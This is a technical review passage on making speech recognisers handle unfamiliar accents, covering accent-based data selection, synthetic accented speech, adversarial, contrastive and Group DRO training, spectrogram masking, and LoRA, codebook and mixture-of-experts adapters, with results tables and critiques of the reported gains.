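If some accents help more than others, a team could choose those most similar to the accent it wants to serve. Owodunni, Yadavalli and colleagues (2024), in *AccentFold*, developed a way of doing this and tested it on AfriSpeech-200. Their method works as follows:

1. They fine-tune XLS-R to do three things at once: transcribe speech, name the accent, and tell clinical from general text. Transcription has a weight of 0.7 in the training loss, accent 0.2 and subject 0.1.
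2. They run every recording through the model and take the output of its last Transformer layer as a vector.
3. They represent each accent by the median of its vectors, taken separately for each component.
4. For a target accent, they measure the cosine similarity between its median vector and those of the available accents, and pick the 20 closest.
5. They fine-tune a fresh XLS-R on recordings of those 20 accents.

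The vectors tend to group accents by region and language family. Speakers who gave their accent as both Igbo and Yoruba fall between those two groups. Many of the accents the method picks are not the geographically closest to the target.

Owodunni and colleagues repeated the procedure for 41 accents that appear only in the test data. Average WER was 33.2% with AccentFold, 34.8% with the 20 geographically closest accents and 36.7% with 20 accents chosen at random. They report a gain of 4.6%, which is the relative reduction in WER compared with choosing by geography. Compared with a random choice, AccentFold lowers WER by 3.5 percentage points, while choosing by geography lowers it by 1.9.

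The comparison didn't hold the amount of training speech fixed. AfriSpeech-200 has 15,407 Yoruba recordings and 105 Berom ones, so including Yoruba adds far more training speech than including Berom. AccentFold may do better partly because it more often picks accents with more recordings. In a test on one accent, Bini, the choice of training accents mattered less as the researchers included more of them.

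It is also unclear how well the figures measure performance on the target accents. The paper describes the test set in one place as recordings of the target accent only, and in another as recordings of all 108 test accents. The second description fits the results better, because WER with AccentFold had a standard deviation of just 1.3 points across the 41 targets, whereas the WER of Olatunji and colleagues' fine-tuned Whisper varied far more between accents. If every model was tested on the same 108 accents, the 3.5-point difference is mostly evidence that AccentFold produces a better general training set.

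AccentFold also has a practical limit. Owodunni and colleagues give the example of a company that cannot find speakers of the accent it needs. The company could use AccentFold only if it had some audio of the accent, though it would not need transcripts. Choosing by geography requires no recordings of the accent.

Another approach chooses recordings by how uncertain the model is about them, without using accent labels. Dossou (2023), in *Advancing African-Accented English Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned a model on 30% of the AfriSpeech-200 training data, then had it transcribe each remaining recording ten times with random parts of the network switched off. Dossou took a large spread in WER across the ten transcripts as a sign that the model was uncertain about the recording, added the most uncertain recordings to the training set, and repeated the process for three rounds, ending with 60%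 to 65% of the data. On general text, average WER across four models was 27% lower in relative terms than after fine-tuning on all of the data.

Most of that improvement probably has another cause. XLSR-53 trained on randomly selected recordings had a WER of 11.1% on general text, against 23.6% for the full-data baseline, which came from an earlier paper. Discarding recordings at random should not halve the error rate, so the two training runs must have differed in other ways. Random selection is a more informative baseline. Compared with it, choosing by uncertainty lowered WER from 11.1% to 10.1% on general text and from 35.7% to 24.6% on clinical text. The clinical gain is large, but the uncertain clinical recordings may contain difficult medical terms more often than difficult accents.

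### Synthetic accented speech

A team that cannot record enough speakers can generate speech instead. There are three main techniques:

- **Text-to-speech** turns a sentence into audio. Many current systems can also copy a voice from a short sample.
- **Voice conversion** changes whose voice a recording seems to be in and largely preserves the accent and timing.
- **Accent conversion** changes the accent while keeping the words and, as far as possible, the voice.

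In each case the team already knows what the words are, so it doesn't have to transcribe the recordings. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* examines whether such recordings help because a recogniser learns an accent's typical pronunciations from them or because it merely becomes more tolerant of odd pronunciations.

They started with an American speaker's recordings and broke each one into phonemes (individual speech sounds), noting the length, pitch and loudness of each. They adapted a text-to-speech system to an Indian or a Korean speaker of English, using ten recordings, or about 36 seconds of speech. A language model then edited the phonemes to fit the accent. For Indian English, it could change the first sound of "will" to a "v". As a control, they replaced the same proportion of phonemes with random ones, 19% for Indian English and 35% for Korean English.

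They fine-tuned the base version of wav2vec 2.0 on 500 recordings of each kind and tested it on real speech from three speakers of each accent. The table shows WER averaged over the three speakers.

| Fine-tuning recordings | Indian English | Korean English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Synthetic, adapted to the speaker, phonemes unedited | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| Synthetic, phonemes edited by the language model | 16.9% | 15.8% |
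| Real | 11.4% | 12.7% |

Most of the gain came before any pronunciation edits. The edits lowered WER by another 0.6 points for Indian English and 1.9 for Korean English. Random substitutions worked almost as well as the language model's edits for Indian English and were only modestly worse for Korean English. This is surprising because the random substitutions ruined much of the audio. Whisper small had a WER of 93.4% on the Korean English recordings with random substitutions and 33.8% on those with the language model's edits.

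The researchers also gave the synthesiser phonemes that human annotators had transcribed from real Indian speakers. The results were usually within a point of those from random substitution. Adding the real speakers' timing and pitch brought the advantage over random substitution to about two points at most. These comparisons used a test set of only 96 recordings, but they agree with the larger experiment. Much of the benefit seems to come from training on varied pronunciations, whatever the variation. Random substitutions belong to no particular accent, so they might help with accents that nobody has imitated, but the researchers tested only the two accents they had synthesised.

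In this study, synthetic recordings helped only when there were few real ones. With three real recordings of Indian English, adding 500 synthetic ones lowered WER from 19.5% to 16.8% and made the result depend much less on which three were picked. From about eight real recordings onwards, the model did better without the synthetic speech. For Korean English, the threshold was about 25. At the average length of the study's reference recordings, that is roughly 30 seconds of speech for Indian English and 90 seconds for Korean English. The study always used 500 synthetic recordings, so a smaller share might have kept helping.

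Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?*, varied the share of synthetic speech in the training data, using English telephone calls to a bank. WER was 8.7% with real training speech only. With the total fixed at about 54 hours and room echo added to the synthetic speech, WER was 8.5% when 30% of the speech was synthetic and 9.3% when half was. WER did not change smoothly with the share and each setting was trained only once, so differences of 0.2 points could be chance. Keeping all the real speech and adding an equal amount of synthetic speech lowered WER to 8.0% with echo but left it at 8.7% without. Synthetic speech is usually too clean, and making it sound worse brought it closer to real calls. The study did not look at accents.

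Air traffic control combines noisy radio with many non-native accents. In *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition*, Bagat, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper small on 72 minutes of real transcribed radio speech and tried adding an equal amount of synthetic speech of different kinds. To produce accented speech, they adapted a program that normally makes non-native speech sound native to do the reverse. They discarded about 35% of its output as too garbled. The table shows the best result for each kind of synthetic speech.

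| Synthetic speech added to the real recordings | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| Native speech converted to L2 accents | 21.6% |
| Text-to-speech with a native-like accent | 21.7% |
| The same speech in other voices | 22.5% |
| L2 speech converted to a native accent | 25.9% |

The researchers conclude that a variety of accents matters more than a variety of speakers. This only appears to contradict Yong and colleagues, because voice conversion gives a recording a new voice but leaves the original speaker's pronunciation and timing largely intact, whereas a newly recruited speaker brings new ones. The table is also only weak evidence that accent matters. Once the researchers had added radio noise to native-like text-to-speech and limited its frequency range, it helped as much as converted L2 accents. Converting L2 speech to a native accent made recognition worse, but the quality of the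 converted audio may have been the cause. The recordings have no accent labels, so nobody can tell whether any of the test accents were unseen.

All of these methods except plain text-to-speech need at least a few recordings of accented speech. *Accent Vector* avoids this by taking the accent from native speech in another language. The researchers trained only a LoRA add-on for the XTTS2 synthesiser, with about 8 million parameters instead of the 378 million in full fine-tuning. The accent is the change in the weights:

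τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

where θ_pre stands for the original weights and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning. The synthesiser then runs with the weights θ_pre + ατ. Setting α to 0 gives the original synthesiser, and raising it towards 1 strengthens the accent. The researchers can also add two accents together, for example to imitate a Spanish speaker who has lived in Britain.

The next table shows how convincing the accents were. The second and third columns give the probability that an accent classifier assigned to the intended accent before and after fine-tuning. The fourth column gives how often 16 listeners picked the correct accent from seven options, and the last gives Whisper medium's WER on the synthetic speech.

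| Accent | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | Listeners correct | Whisper WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 23.3% | 56.7% | 78% | 5.5% |
| Hindi | 2.2% | 24.2% | 78% | 10.4% |
| Mandarin | 27.4% | 33.8% | 71% | 34.4% |
| French | 12.2% | 23.2% | 66% | 18.9% |
| Spanish | 15.5% | 39.7% | 54% | 17.3% |
| German | 14.3% | 27.4% | 54% | 11.0% |

Listeners did far better than the 14% expected from guessing. Whisper's errors are harder to interpret, because they could come from a realistic accent or from poor synthesis. The Mandarin-accented speech had the highest WER and listeners rated it the least natural, which suggests that poor synthesis caused at least some of the errors. The researchers did not train a recogniser on any of this speech. Random phoneme changes were nearly as useful as careful ones in the few-shot study, so a recogniser might learn something even from the flawed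 recordings. Showing that the accents themselves helped would require a comparison with random changes.

The method saves the most effort for L2 accents, because recordings in major languages are much easier to find than recordings of their speakers using English. The Hindi version needed 27 hours of native Hindi speech. Accents within English still need their own recordings, and the British version needed 8.9 hours of them.

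## Training a recogniser to ignore accent

Developers can change the training loss as well as the recordings. One aim is an accent-invariant encoder, which produces similar vectors for the same words whatever the speaker's accent. If a Newcastle speaker's "like" gives nearly the same vectors as an American's, an output layer trained only on American speech can still transcribe it. Researchers hope that an encoder trained to do this for several accents will also do it for accents absent from training.

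### Adversarial training

In domain-adversarial training, a second network, the accent classifier, takes the encoder's vectors and predicts the speaker's accent. Each training step improves the classifier and also changes the encoder so that the classifier does worse. The encoder still has to support transcription, so its objective is to minimise

L = L_ASR − λ L_accent

L_ASR is the transcription loss. L_accent is the classifier's loss, which rises as the classifier gives the correct accent a lower probability. The weight λ sets how much removing accent counts relative to transcribing correctly.

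A component called a gradient reversal layer sits between the two networks. It passes the vectors to the classifier unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the classifier's gradient by −λ. The encoder's weights therefore change by

θ ← θ − η (∂L_ASR/∂θ − λ ∂L_accent/∂θ)

where η is the learning rate. Engineers discard the classifier after training. The classifier needs an accent label for each recording but no transcript, so untranscribed speech can contribute to the accent term.

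Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training. A negative λ gives multi-task learning, which makes accents easier to tell apart. Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018), in *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*, compared multi-task learning with gradient reversal, using speaker identity instead of accent. Reversing the gradient from the start could make training diverge, so they raised λ slowly from 0 to 0.2. On read newspaper text, WER was 5.6% to 5.9% with either method and 5.9% with neither. They suggest that both methods acted as a general constraint on the weights, which would explain why opposite gradients had similar effects.

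*REDAT* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with an ideal accent classifier, the reversed gradient trains the encoder to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the accents' distributions, a measure of how much they differ. Suppose the encoder's vectors z for accent i follow the distribution P_i(z). The best possible classifier gives accent i the probability P_i(z) / Σ_j P_j(z). Substituting this into the objective leaves a constant plus the divergence, which is zero only when all the accents have the same distribution. The proof covers only the accents in training. The divergence also includes differences in what people say, so if British and American users make different requests, matching the distributions perfectly would remove some of that difference too.

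The measured gains are mostly small. In *Domain Adversarial Training for Accented Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) used 360 hours of transcribed standard Mandarin and 600 hours of accented speech from six provinces. Adversarial training on the accented speech without transcripts, with λ at 0.03, lowered the average CER on the six accents from 17.3% to 16.6%. Ordinary training with transcripts of those 600 hours lowered it to 10.6%. They also adapted separate models to three of the accents. With human transcripts for these accents, adding adversarial training lowered CER for one and raised it slightly for the other two.

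Hu and colleagues trained on 23,000 hours of American, British and Indian English and tested on Australian English. They report a relative reduction in WER of up to 13% compared with models that take an accent label as input, but those models have no label for Australian speech, so the researchers had to give them a wrong one. Compared with a model trained on all the data without labels, the reduction was 1.4%. This reduction rose to 2.4% when they replaced the three country labels with eight groups that a clustering program had found in the recordings.

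Das, Bodapati and colleagues (2021), in *Best of Both Worlds*, applied the method to a recogniser already trained on audiobooks. They fine-tuned it on transcribed US recordings from Common Voice and gave the classifier untranscribed recordings of six other accents. Ordinary fine-tuning on the US speech reduced the average WER on the six accents from 25.68% to 19.39%. Adversarial training gave 19.42%, so the reversed gradient did not help. The researchers attributed this to the classifier starting out untrained and being unable to catch up with a strong encoder.

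They then trained the classifier alone before starting the adversarial stage. WER fell to 19.29%, and the model did better than ordinary fine-tuning on five of the six accents, all except England. The largest gain was 0.5 points, for Australian speakers. The paper's headline improvement of 33% is relative to the original model before any fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of it.

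A large λ can make transcription much worse. Avram, Antonie and colleagues (2026, *ROMPAR*) fine-tuned Parakeet on parliamentary speech from Romania and Moldova, with classifiers for dialect, age and gender. WER was 15.75% without adversarial training and 20.15% with λ fixed at 0.5 for all three classifiers. One likely reason is that a classifier's loss has no upper limit, so the encoder can keep lowering its own objective by making the classifier more confidently wrong, even as transcription gets worse.

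Avram and colleagues therefore shrank the weight during training, with λ(t) = 0.5 e^(−γt) at step t, and WER fell to 14.88%. The size of this effect is surprising, because with their batch size and γ of 0.0001, λ would have fallen only to about 0.34 by the end of training. The study reports one figure per setting, so repeated runs would help to show how much of the improvement was due to chance. Both dialects were in the training data, and the paper doesn't give a separate WER for each.

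### Matching recordings of the same sentence

Supervised contrastive learning tells the encoder which recordings should have similar vectors, and needs no accent labels. Thai and colleagues added it to the CTC fine-tuning of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. Two recordings form a positive pair if different speakers read the same sentence. All other pairs in a batch are negative. The method works as follows:

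1. The training program fills each batch with a few sentences, each read by several speakers.
2. It averages the encoder's vectors over each recording, and a small extra network turns the average into a vector z of length 1.
3. The contrastive loss pulls positive pairs together and pushes negative pairs apart.

For a recording i, the loss is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{j∈P(i)} log [ exp(z_i·z_j / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(z_i·z_k / τ) ]

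where P(i) is the set of recordings of the same sentence, k runs over every other recording in the batch, and the temperature τ is 0.1. The term in square brackets has the same form as in wav2vec 2.0's pretraining loss, but the transcripts now decide which pairs should match.

Suppose a batch has four sentences, each read by four people. Each recording then forms three positive pairs and 12 negative pairs. If all similarities are equal, the loss is log 15, or about 2.7. If the positive pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and the negative pairs 0.3, the loss falls to 1.11. Its minimum is about 1.10, because the probability is split among three positive pairs.

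The full objective is L_CTC + λL_con, where L_con is the average of L_i over the recordings chosen as reference points in the batch. Thai and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 0.1 over the first tenth of training. The table shows WER in leave-one-accent-out tests on L2-ARCTIC.

| Encoder | CTC only | CTC + contrastive | CTC only, with language model | CTC + contrastive, with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
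| wav2vec 2.0 base | 18.0% | 15.3% | 18.4% | 14.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 10.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| WavLM base | 15.5% | 13.8% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| WavLM large | 12.2% | 11.3% | 8.0% | 6.7% |

The relative reduction for the large wav2vec 2.0 was 29% without a language model and 26% with one. For the other encoders it ranged from 7% to 19%. Thai and colleagues also list Bagat and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Whisper and accent-specific LoRA add-ons (12.6%) as baselines. The same encoder with CTC alone is a better baseline because it shares the architecture and training settings.

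Contrastive training reduced the differences between speakers, shrinking the average distance between the large wav2vec 2.0's vectors for the same sentence by 17%. But the training and test sentences overlap, which favours a loss that groups recordings by sentence. On new sentences in familiar accents, the loss cut errors by 16% for the large wav2vec 2.0 without a language model, and by only 1% for the large WavLM.

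An earlier version matches letters, so it doesn't need repeated sentences. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Accented Speech Recognition*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2021) treated the "b" of "boy" and the "b" of "hub" as a positive pair, and did the same with altered copies of the same recording. They trained a small model from scratch on 262 hours of speech from five mostly English-speaking countries, then tested it on African, Hong Kong, Indian, Philippine and Singaporean accents. The contrastive loss alone lowered average WER from 46.2% to 44.9%. Adding noise, masked spectrograms and synthetic speech to ordinary training lowered it to 40.5%, and combining these with the contrastive loss lowered it to 36.9%. Much of the gain therefore came from varied training audio, but the contrastive loss helped more when combined with it.

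### Giving more weight to the worst-served accents

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over all recordings, so an accent with few recordings has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

L_DRO = max_g L_g

where L_g is the average loss for accent group g. This does not force the encoder to ignore accent, but it penalises a model that does well on some accents by neglecting others.

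*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* tested this loss with Whisper and Seamless on EdAcc, whose speakers the study divides into 26 groups. The researchers trained small adapters and combined four losses:

L_total = L_ERM + L_DRO + 0.06 L_SD + 0.01 L_IRM

L_ERM is the ordinary average loss. L_SD (spectral decoupling) adds a penalty on the squared size of the model's output scores, which discourages overconfidence. L_IRM (invariant risk minimisation) is smallest when the same output scaling is best for every group.

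The table gives the unweighted mean WER across accent groups and the gap between the best and worst groups in percentage points. All figures are for the large versions of the models.

| Training | Whisper, average WER | Whisper, gap | Seamless, average WER | Seamless, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 114.0 | 65.3% | 52.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% | 30.1 | 29.4% | 43.3 |
| Group DRO | 33.3% | 37.6 | 28.1% | 36.0 |
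| Spectral decoupling | 35.7% | 31.5 | 26.3% | 28.5 |
| All four losses | 24.1% | 30.8 | 27.1% | 37.6 |

The combined loss cut average WER by 58.7% for Whisper and 58.5% for Seamless compared with the pretrained models, and by 9.7% and 7.8% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The pretrained baseline is also unusually weak. A gap of 114 points means that pretrained Whisper made more errors than there were words for at least one accent, probably because it output words that nobody said. Any kind of fine-tuning may have stopped much of this.

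On Whisper, the combined loss produced about the same gap as ordinary fine-tuning. On Seamless, it narrowed the gap by 5.7 points, but spectral decoupling alone did better on both measures. Group DRO alone gave a higher average WER than ordinary fine-tuning at all five Whisper sizes. The study describes no test on held-out accents, so it provides no evidence about unseen accents.

Group DRO can fail because a high loss does not always mean poor recognition. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, showed this for CTC models trained on several languages at once. In practice, Group DRO gives each group g a weight q_g and updates it by

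q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h)

where η here sets the speed of the update. Suppose η is 0.01, and one group's loss stays at 100 while another's stays at 50. Each update multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 1.65, and after ten updates it is roughly 150 to 1.

CTC loss tends to grow with the length of a recording, because the probability of each alignment is a product with one factor per step. Spanish had many long recordings in the study, so Group DRO gave it a large weight, although it was among the best-recognised languages. To correct this, Bartelds and colleagues computed each group's loss on batches with the same total duration, and replaced L_g in the update with L_g / (q_g + α), so that a group that already has a large weight gains weight more slowly.

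Group DRO raised the CER of the worst language in 7 of 14 comparisons with ordinary training, and raised the average CER in all 14. The corrected version lowered the worst language's CER every time. Its largest improvement was on a set of languages where Cantonese was the worst. Cantonese had a CER of 97.2% after ordinary training, 102.9% with Group DRO and 51.4% with the correction.

The groups in this study were languages, but L2 speakers who read slowly also produce longer recordings of the same sentence, so CTC recognisers probably have a similar problem with accents. Whisper doesn't use CTC, so its poor results with Group DRO must have another cause. Some EdAcc groups may have recordings that are hard to transcribe, which keeps their loss high however much weight they get.

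### Masking the accent in the audio

A different approach removes accent cues from the input. Sameti, Moridani and colleagues (2025), in *Accent-Invariant Automatic Speech Recognition via Saliency-Driven Spectrogram Masking*, worked on the spectrogram, the grid of energy by time and frequency that Whisper takes as input:

1. A convolutional network learns to name the accent from the spectrogram. For English it chose among six accents and was right 74.6% of the time.
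2. Grad-CAM, a technique for explaining image classifiers, scores each point from 0 to 1 by its influence on the prediction.
3. A program blanks out every point that scores 0.7 or more, about 80% of those between 0.5 and 0.7, and about 2.5% of those between 0.3 and 0.5. It leaves the rest alone.
4. The researchers fine-tune Whisper on the masked spectrograms together with the original training data.

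The table shows WER for Whisper tiny. SpecAugment, the main comparison, masks random bands of time and frequency.

| Fine-tuning | LibriSpeech | Accented speech | Unseen accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 42.0% | 34.7% |
| LibriSpeech | 7.0% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| With SpecAugment | 7.3% | 27.0% | 30.1% |
| With accent masking | 6.8% | 23.4% | 26.7% |

Accent masking lowered WER on unseen accents by 2.6 points compared with fine-tuning on LibriSpeech, and by 3.4 points compared with random masking. The source of the gain is uncertain. According to the paper, the augmented data included accented recordings, whereas the plain baseline was trained on LibriSpeech, so some of the improvement may come from the extra recordings. In addition, the classifier's "standard" examples were audiobooks, while most of its accented examples were video calls. It could therefore have learned to recognise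 the sound of a call, and the masks may partly hide that instead of accent.

The researchers repeated the test on Persian, where the classifier was 95% accurate. For Whisper medium, accent masking lowered WER on regional accents from 70.4% to 67.5% but raised it on standard Persian from 30.7% to 31.1%. Three of the regional accents were absent from training, but the paper gives no separate figures for them.

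### Whether a recogniser needs to know the accent

The main objection to removing accent information is that the recogniser can use it to decode words. When a Newcastle speaker's "like" sounds close to "lake", the vowel alone is ambiguous. Information about the accent favours "like", and without it the recogniser has only the neighbouring words to go on.

The effect of removing accent information may depend mainly on the layer where it is removed. An encoder could use accent in its early layers to interpret vowels, then discard it once the word is clear. Trained encoders already seem to do something like this. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, found accent easiest to identify in layers 2 to 4 of the 12-layer base version of wav2vec 2.0. In HuBERT, a similar encoder, *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026) found accent information strongest in layers 6 and 9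 and weaker in later ones. If later layers hold little accent information, a reversed gradient applied there has little to remove. That fits the tiny gains of Das and colleagues, who attached their classifier just before the output layer. But Hu and colleagues attached theirs after the second of five encoder layers, and their gain on Australian speech was also small.

Parekh tested the objection more directly by removing accent information from a finished model. The experiment used 100 Common Voice recordings for each of seven accents. Parekh found eight directions in the layer-3 vectors that best distinguished the accents, and halved each vector's component along them:

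e′ = e − 0.5 UUᵀe

where e is the original vector and the columns of U are the eight directions. Average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best and worst accents from 21.3 to 21.7 points. WER rose most for Welsh speakers (0.7 points) and Malaysian speakers (0.6), and fell by 0.1 for US speakers. Parekh concludes that the directions that separate accents also help to separate speech sounds.

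The result is in the direction expected from the objection, but the changes are tiny. At about ten words per recording, the Welsh increase amounts to seven words. The later layers were also not retrained on the altered vectors, as they would be in adversarial training. A second experiment is slightly more informative. Parekh added inaudible noise designed to cause errors, and steered its effect along either the accent directions or random ones. The gap grew to 31.8 points with the accent directions and 30.9 with the random ones, and the accent directions did more harm for six of the seven accents.

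The training experiments suggest that it matters what is removed. In adversarial training, a reversed gradient penalises anything that reveals the accent, including cues that distinguish words. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, points out that the usual version also applies the same pressure to every short stretch of sound, although accent cues may be concentrated in a few. Some newer variants learn where to apply the pressure. The contrastive loss requires different sentences to stay apart, and it compares averages over whole recordings, so individual vectors can keep some accent information. These differences may explain why it has produced larger gains than adversarial training, but nobody has compared the two on the same data.

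Using accent labels in training need not hurt recognition of new accents. *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition* (2026) trained specialised sub-networks with accent labels, then continued training without the labels, which lowered the word error rate on unseen accents from 14.2% to 12.5%.

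## Adapters and mixtures of experts for accents

When Bagat and colleagues fully fine-tuned Whisper, it got worse on accents left out of the training. Developers can instead freeze the pretrained weights and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. They can also train one adapter per accent and combine the adapters for each new speaker.

### Adapters and LoRA

An adapter, in its original form, is a small trainable network placed between the layers of a frozen model. It slows the model because it has to run in sequence with the layers around it. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found that two kinds of adapter slowed GPT-2 medium, a language model, by 21% and 30% when it processed one text at a time.

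They proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes existing weight matrices instead of adding layers. For a frozen matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

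Whisper large represents each stretch of sound as a vector of 1,280 numbers, according to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). A 1,280-by-1,280 matrix that maps one such vector to another has 1,638,400 weights. A rank-32 update is the product of a 1,280-by-32 matrix B and a 32-by-1,280 matrix A, which together have 81,920 weights, or 5% as many as the full matrix. But the update can shift the matrix's output along at most 32 independent directions out of 1,280.

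Engineers usually apply LoRA to the attention layers, which have query, key, value and output weight matrices. After training, they can merge the LoRA update into the original weights and store the result, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. A merged model has only one set of weights, so a server using it cannot easily process a Korean speaker and a Scottish speaker in the same batch with a different LoRA for each.

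### No module for a new accent

A module trained on one accent is useful only if the recogniser applies it to the right speakers. Users could state their accent, or a classifier could predict it, but both methods are sometimes wrong. An accent absent from training has no matching module, even if the recogniser identifies the accent correctly.

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, adapt a model to accented speech without training it. They found that accent information is concentrated in a narrow band of middle encoder layers. Their method estimates the average shift between the encoder's vectors for accented and standard speech, then uses the direction of that shift to modify the vectors during transcription. But estimating the direction also requires recordings of accented speech, and a direction estimated from Korean-accented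 speech may not suit a Scottish accent.

Researchers have dealt with unseen accents by searching over the known accents, averaging their modules, training a router to weight them, or dropping accent-specific modules.

### Codebooks and a search over accents

In 2023, Prabhu and colleagues gave each of the five seen accents in MCV-ACCENT a codebook, a set of 50 trainable vectors. Every encoder layer consults the codebook for the speaker's accent. For an encoder vector h and codebook entries c₁ to c₅₀, the layer computes

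h′ = h + Σ_k w_k V c_k, where w_k ∝ exp((Q h)·(K c_k) / √d)

Here Q, K and V are trained matrices, d is the length of the vectors (256), and the weights w_k add up to 1. The formula leaves out a normalisation step. During training, the accent label determines which codebook the layers use.

Test recordings have no accent label, so the decoder chooses a codebook during beam search. Ordinary beam search builds a transcript by extending several partial transcripts at once and keeping the most probable ones at each step. The modified version starts with one partial transcript for each accent seen in training and scores it with that accent's codebook. It ranks all the partial transcripts together, so it gradually discards unsuitable codebooks. For one Welsh speaker, the search included nearly all five accents at the start of the sentence, but England dominated by the end.

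The search added 16% to transcription time. WER fell from 23.7% to 22.9% on the nine unseen accents and from 14.0% to 13.6% on the seen accents. The codebooks and their matrices add about 3 million parameters to a 43-million-parameter model. Enlarging the plain model to the same size left its WER on unseen accents between 23.5% and 23.7%, so the small gain didn't come from size.

Prabhu and colleagues also forced the model to use the same codebook for every speaker. The table shows the resulting WER for four unseen accents.

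| Codebook | New Zealand | Malaysia | India | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain model) | 19.9% | 32.2% | 29.4% | 17.9% |
| Australia | 18.7% | 33.7% | 32.5% | 21.1% |
| England | 21.1% | 32.3% | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| US | 24.7% | 32.4% | 28.1% | 22.2% |
| Chosen by the search | 18.5% | 30.9% | 29.1% | 17.9% |

New Zealand speakers did well with the Australian codebook and badly with the American one, which raised their WER by almost 5 points over the plain model. The search avoided such poor matches, and for Malaysian speakers it beat every fixed codebook, perhaps because different codebooks suited different speakers. For Welsh speakers it brought no gain. The search does not always find the best codebook, since for Indian speakers always using the US one would have lowered WER by a point.

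Training the codebooks barely changed WER on unseen accents, which was 22.86% with trained codebooks and 22.95% with codebooks of untrained random numbers. A codebook may therefore work mainly as a tag that identifies an accent, while the trained matrices in each layer determine how the model uses that tag.

*Improving Self-supervised Pre-training using Accent-Specific Codebooks* (Prabhu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) adds accent-specific codebooks to HuBERT, a self-supervised encoder, starting in pretraining, and fine-tunes on 100 hours of transcribed speech. Replacing the plain encoder with HuBERT, already pretrained on audiobooks and then on Common Voice, lowered the word error rate on unseen accents from 23.7% to 13.1%. Freezing the early layers during fine-tuning lowered it to 12.5%, and the codebooks to 11.9%. Pretraining thus removed far more errors than the codebooks did.

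The 2024 experiments also compared codebooks, which use accent information, with adversarial training, which removes it. With the same HuBERT encoder, WER on unseen accents was 12.5% with adversarial training and 0.6 points lower with codebooks. Codebooks also did better on L2-ARCTIC, which neither model had trained on, with a WER of 21.7% against 22.9% for adversarial training.

### Averaging the accent experts

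Bagat and colleagues developed MAS-LoRA, which trains a separate LoRA, or expert, for each of the six accents in L2-ARCTIC. A recording of accent j passes through the frozen weights and that accent's expert only. If the recogniser doesn't know a speaker's accent, it uses the average of all n experts:

W = W₀ + (1/n) Σ_i α B_i A_i

The sum is a single matrix, so engineers can merge it into the model and transcription takes no longer than before.

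If the accent is known, the matching expert gets a weight of 1/β and the others share the rest equally. The best value was β = 2, which gives the matching expert half the weight and each of the other five a tenth. Using the matching expert alone was worse than averaging all six equally. Each expert trained on less than three hours of speech from three people, so it may have learned peculiarities of those speakers, and averaging it with the others would reduce the effect of these peculiarities.

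The table gives WER for Whisper small. In every row that uses LoRA, it adapts all four attention matrices, and the accent-specific version uses one ordinary shared LoRA in the decoder.

| Fine-tuning | New speakers of familiar accents | Left-out accent | Native speech (LibriSpeech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.77% | 13.77% | 5.78% |
| Full | 12.21% | 17.12% | 7.90% |
| One LoRA for all accents | 13.48% | 12.72% | 7.16% |
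| Accent-specific LoRAs, averaged | 11.77% | 12.55% | 5.95% |

Averaging the experts clearly helped with familiar accents and did little harm to recognition of native speech. On held-out accents, it was only 0.17 points better than a single LoRA. It was almost a point better for Korean speakers but 0.6 points worse for Vietnamese speakers.

The single LoRA had a lower WER on accents left out of training (12.72%) than on accents included in it (13.48%). The unadapted model scored 13.77% in both tests, so the recordings were probably the same, and leaving an accent out of training should not improve recognition of it. More likely, results for this setting vary by nearly a point for other reasons, in which case a difference of 0.17 points is not meaningful. A single LoRA on just the query and value matrices had a WER of 12.32% on familiar accents, which reduces MAS-LoRA's lead there from 1.7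 points to about 0.6.

Accent-specific experts helped only in the encoder. Adding them to the decoder as well gave a WER of 11.90%, no better than the ordinary LoRA. This fits the idea that accent mainly affects how a model processes sounds, not how it combines words. Bagat and colleagues also trained a router to weight the experts, but it brought no improvement.

Mu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts with Multi-Modal and Multi-Granularity LLM Generative Error Correction*, placed the accent experts in a large language model that corrects a recogniser's draft. The language model receives the draft from Whisper large v3 together with Whisper's encoder vectors, and has one LoRA expert per accent. A router combines the experts using a threshold that varies with the input, so the number of experts used can vary too. A final stage also gives the language model several candidate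 transcripts, written as both words and speech sounds. Compared with Whisper without any fine-tuning, the system cut WER by 67% on a multi-accent English dataset. That figure includes whatever ordinary fine-tuning and error correction would have achieved without accent experts.

### Training a router: MoE-CTC

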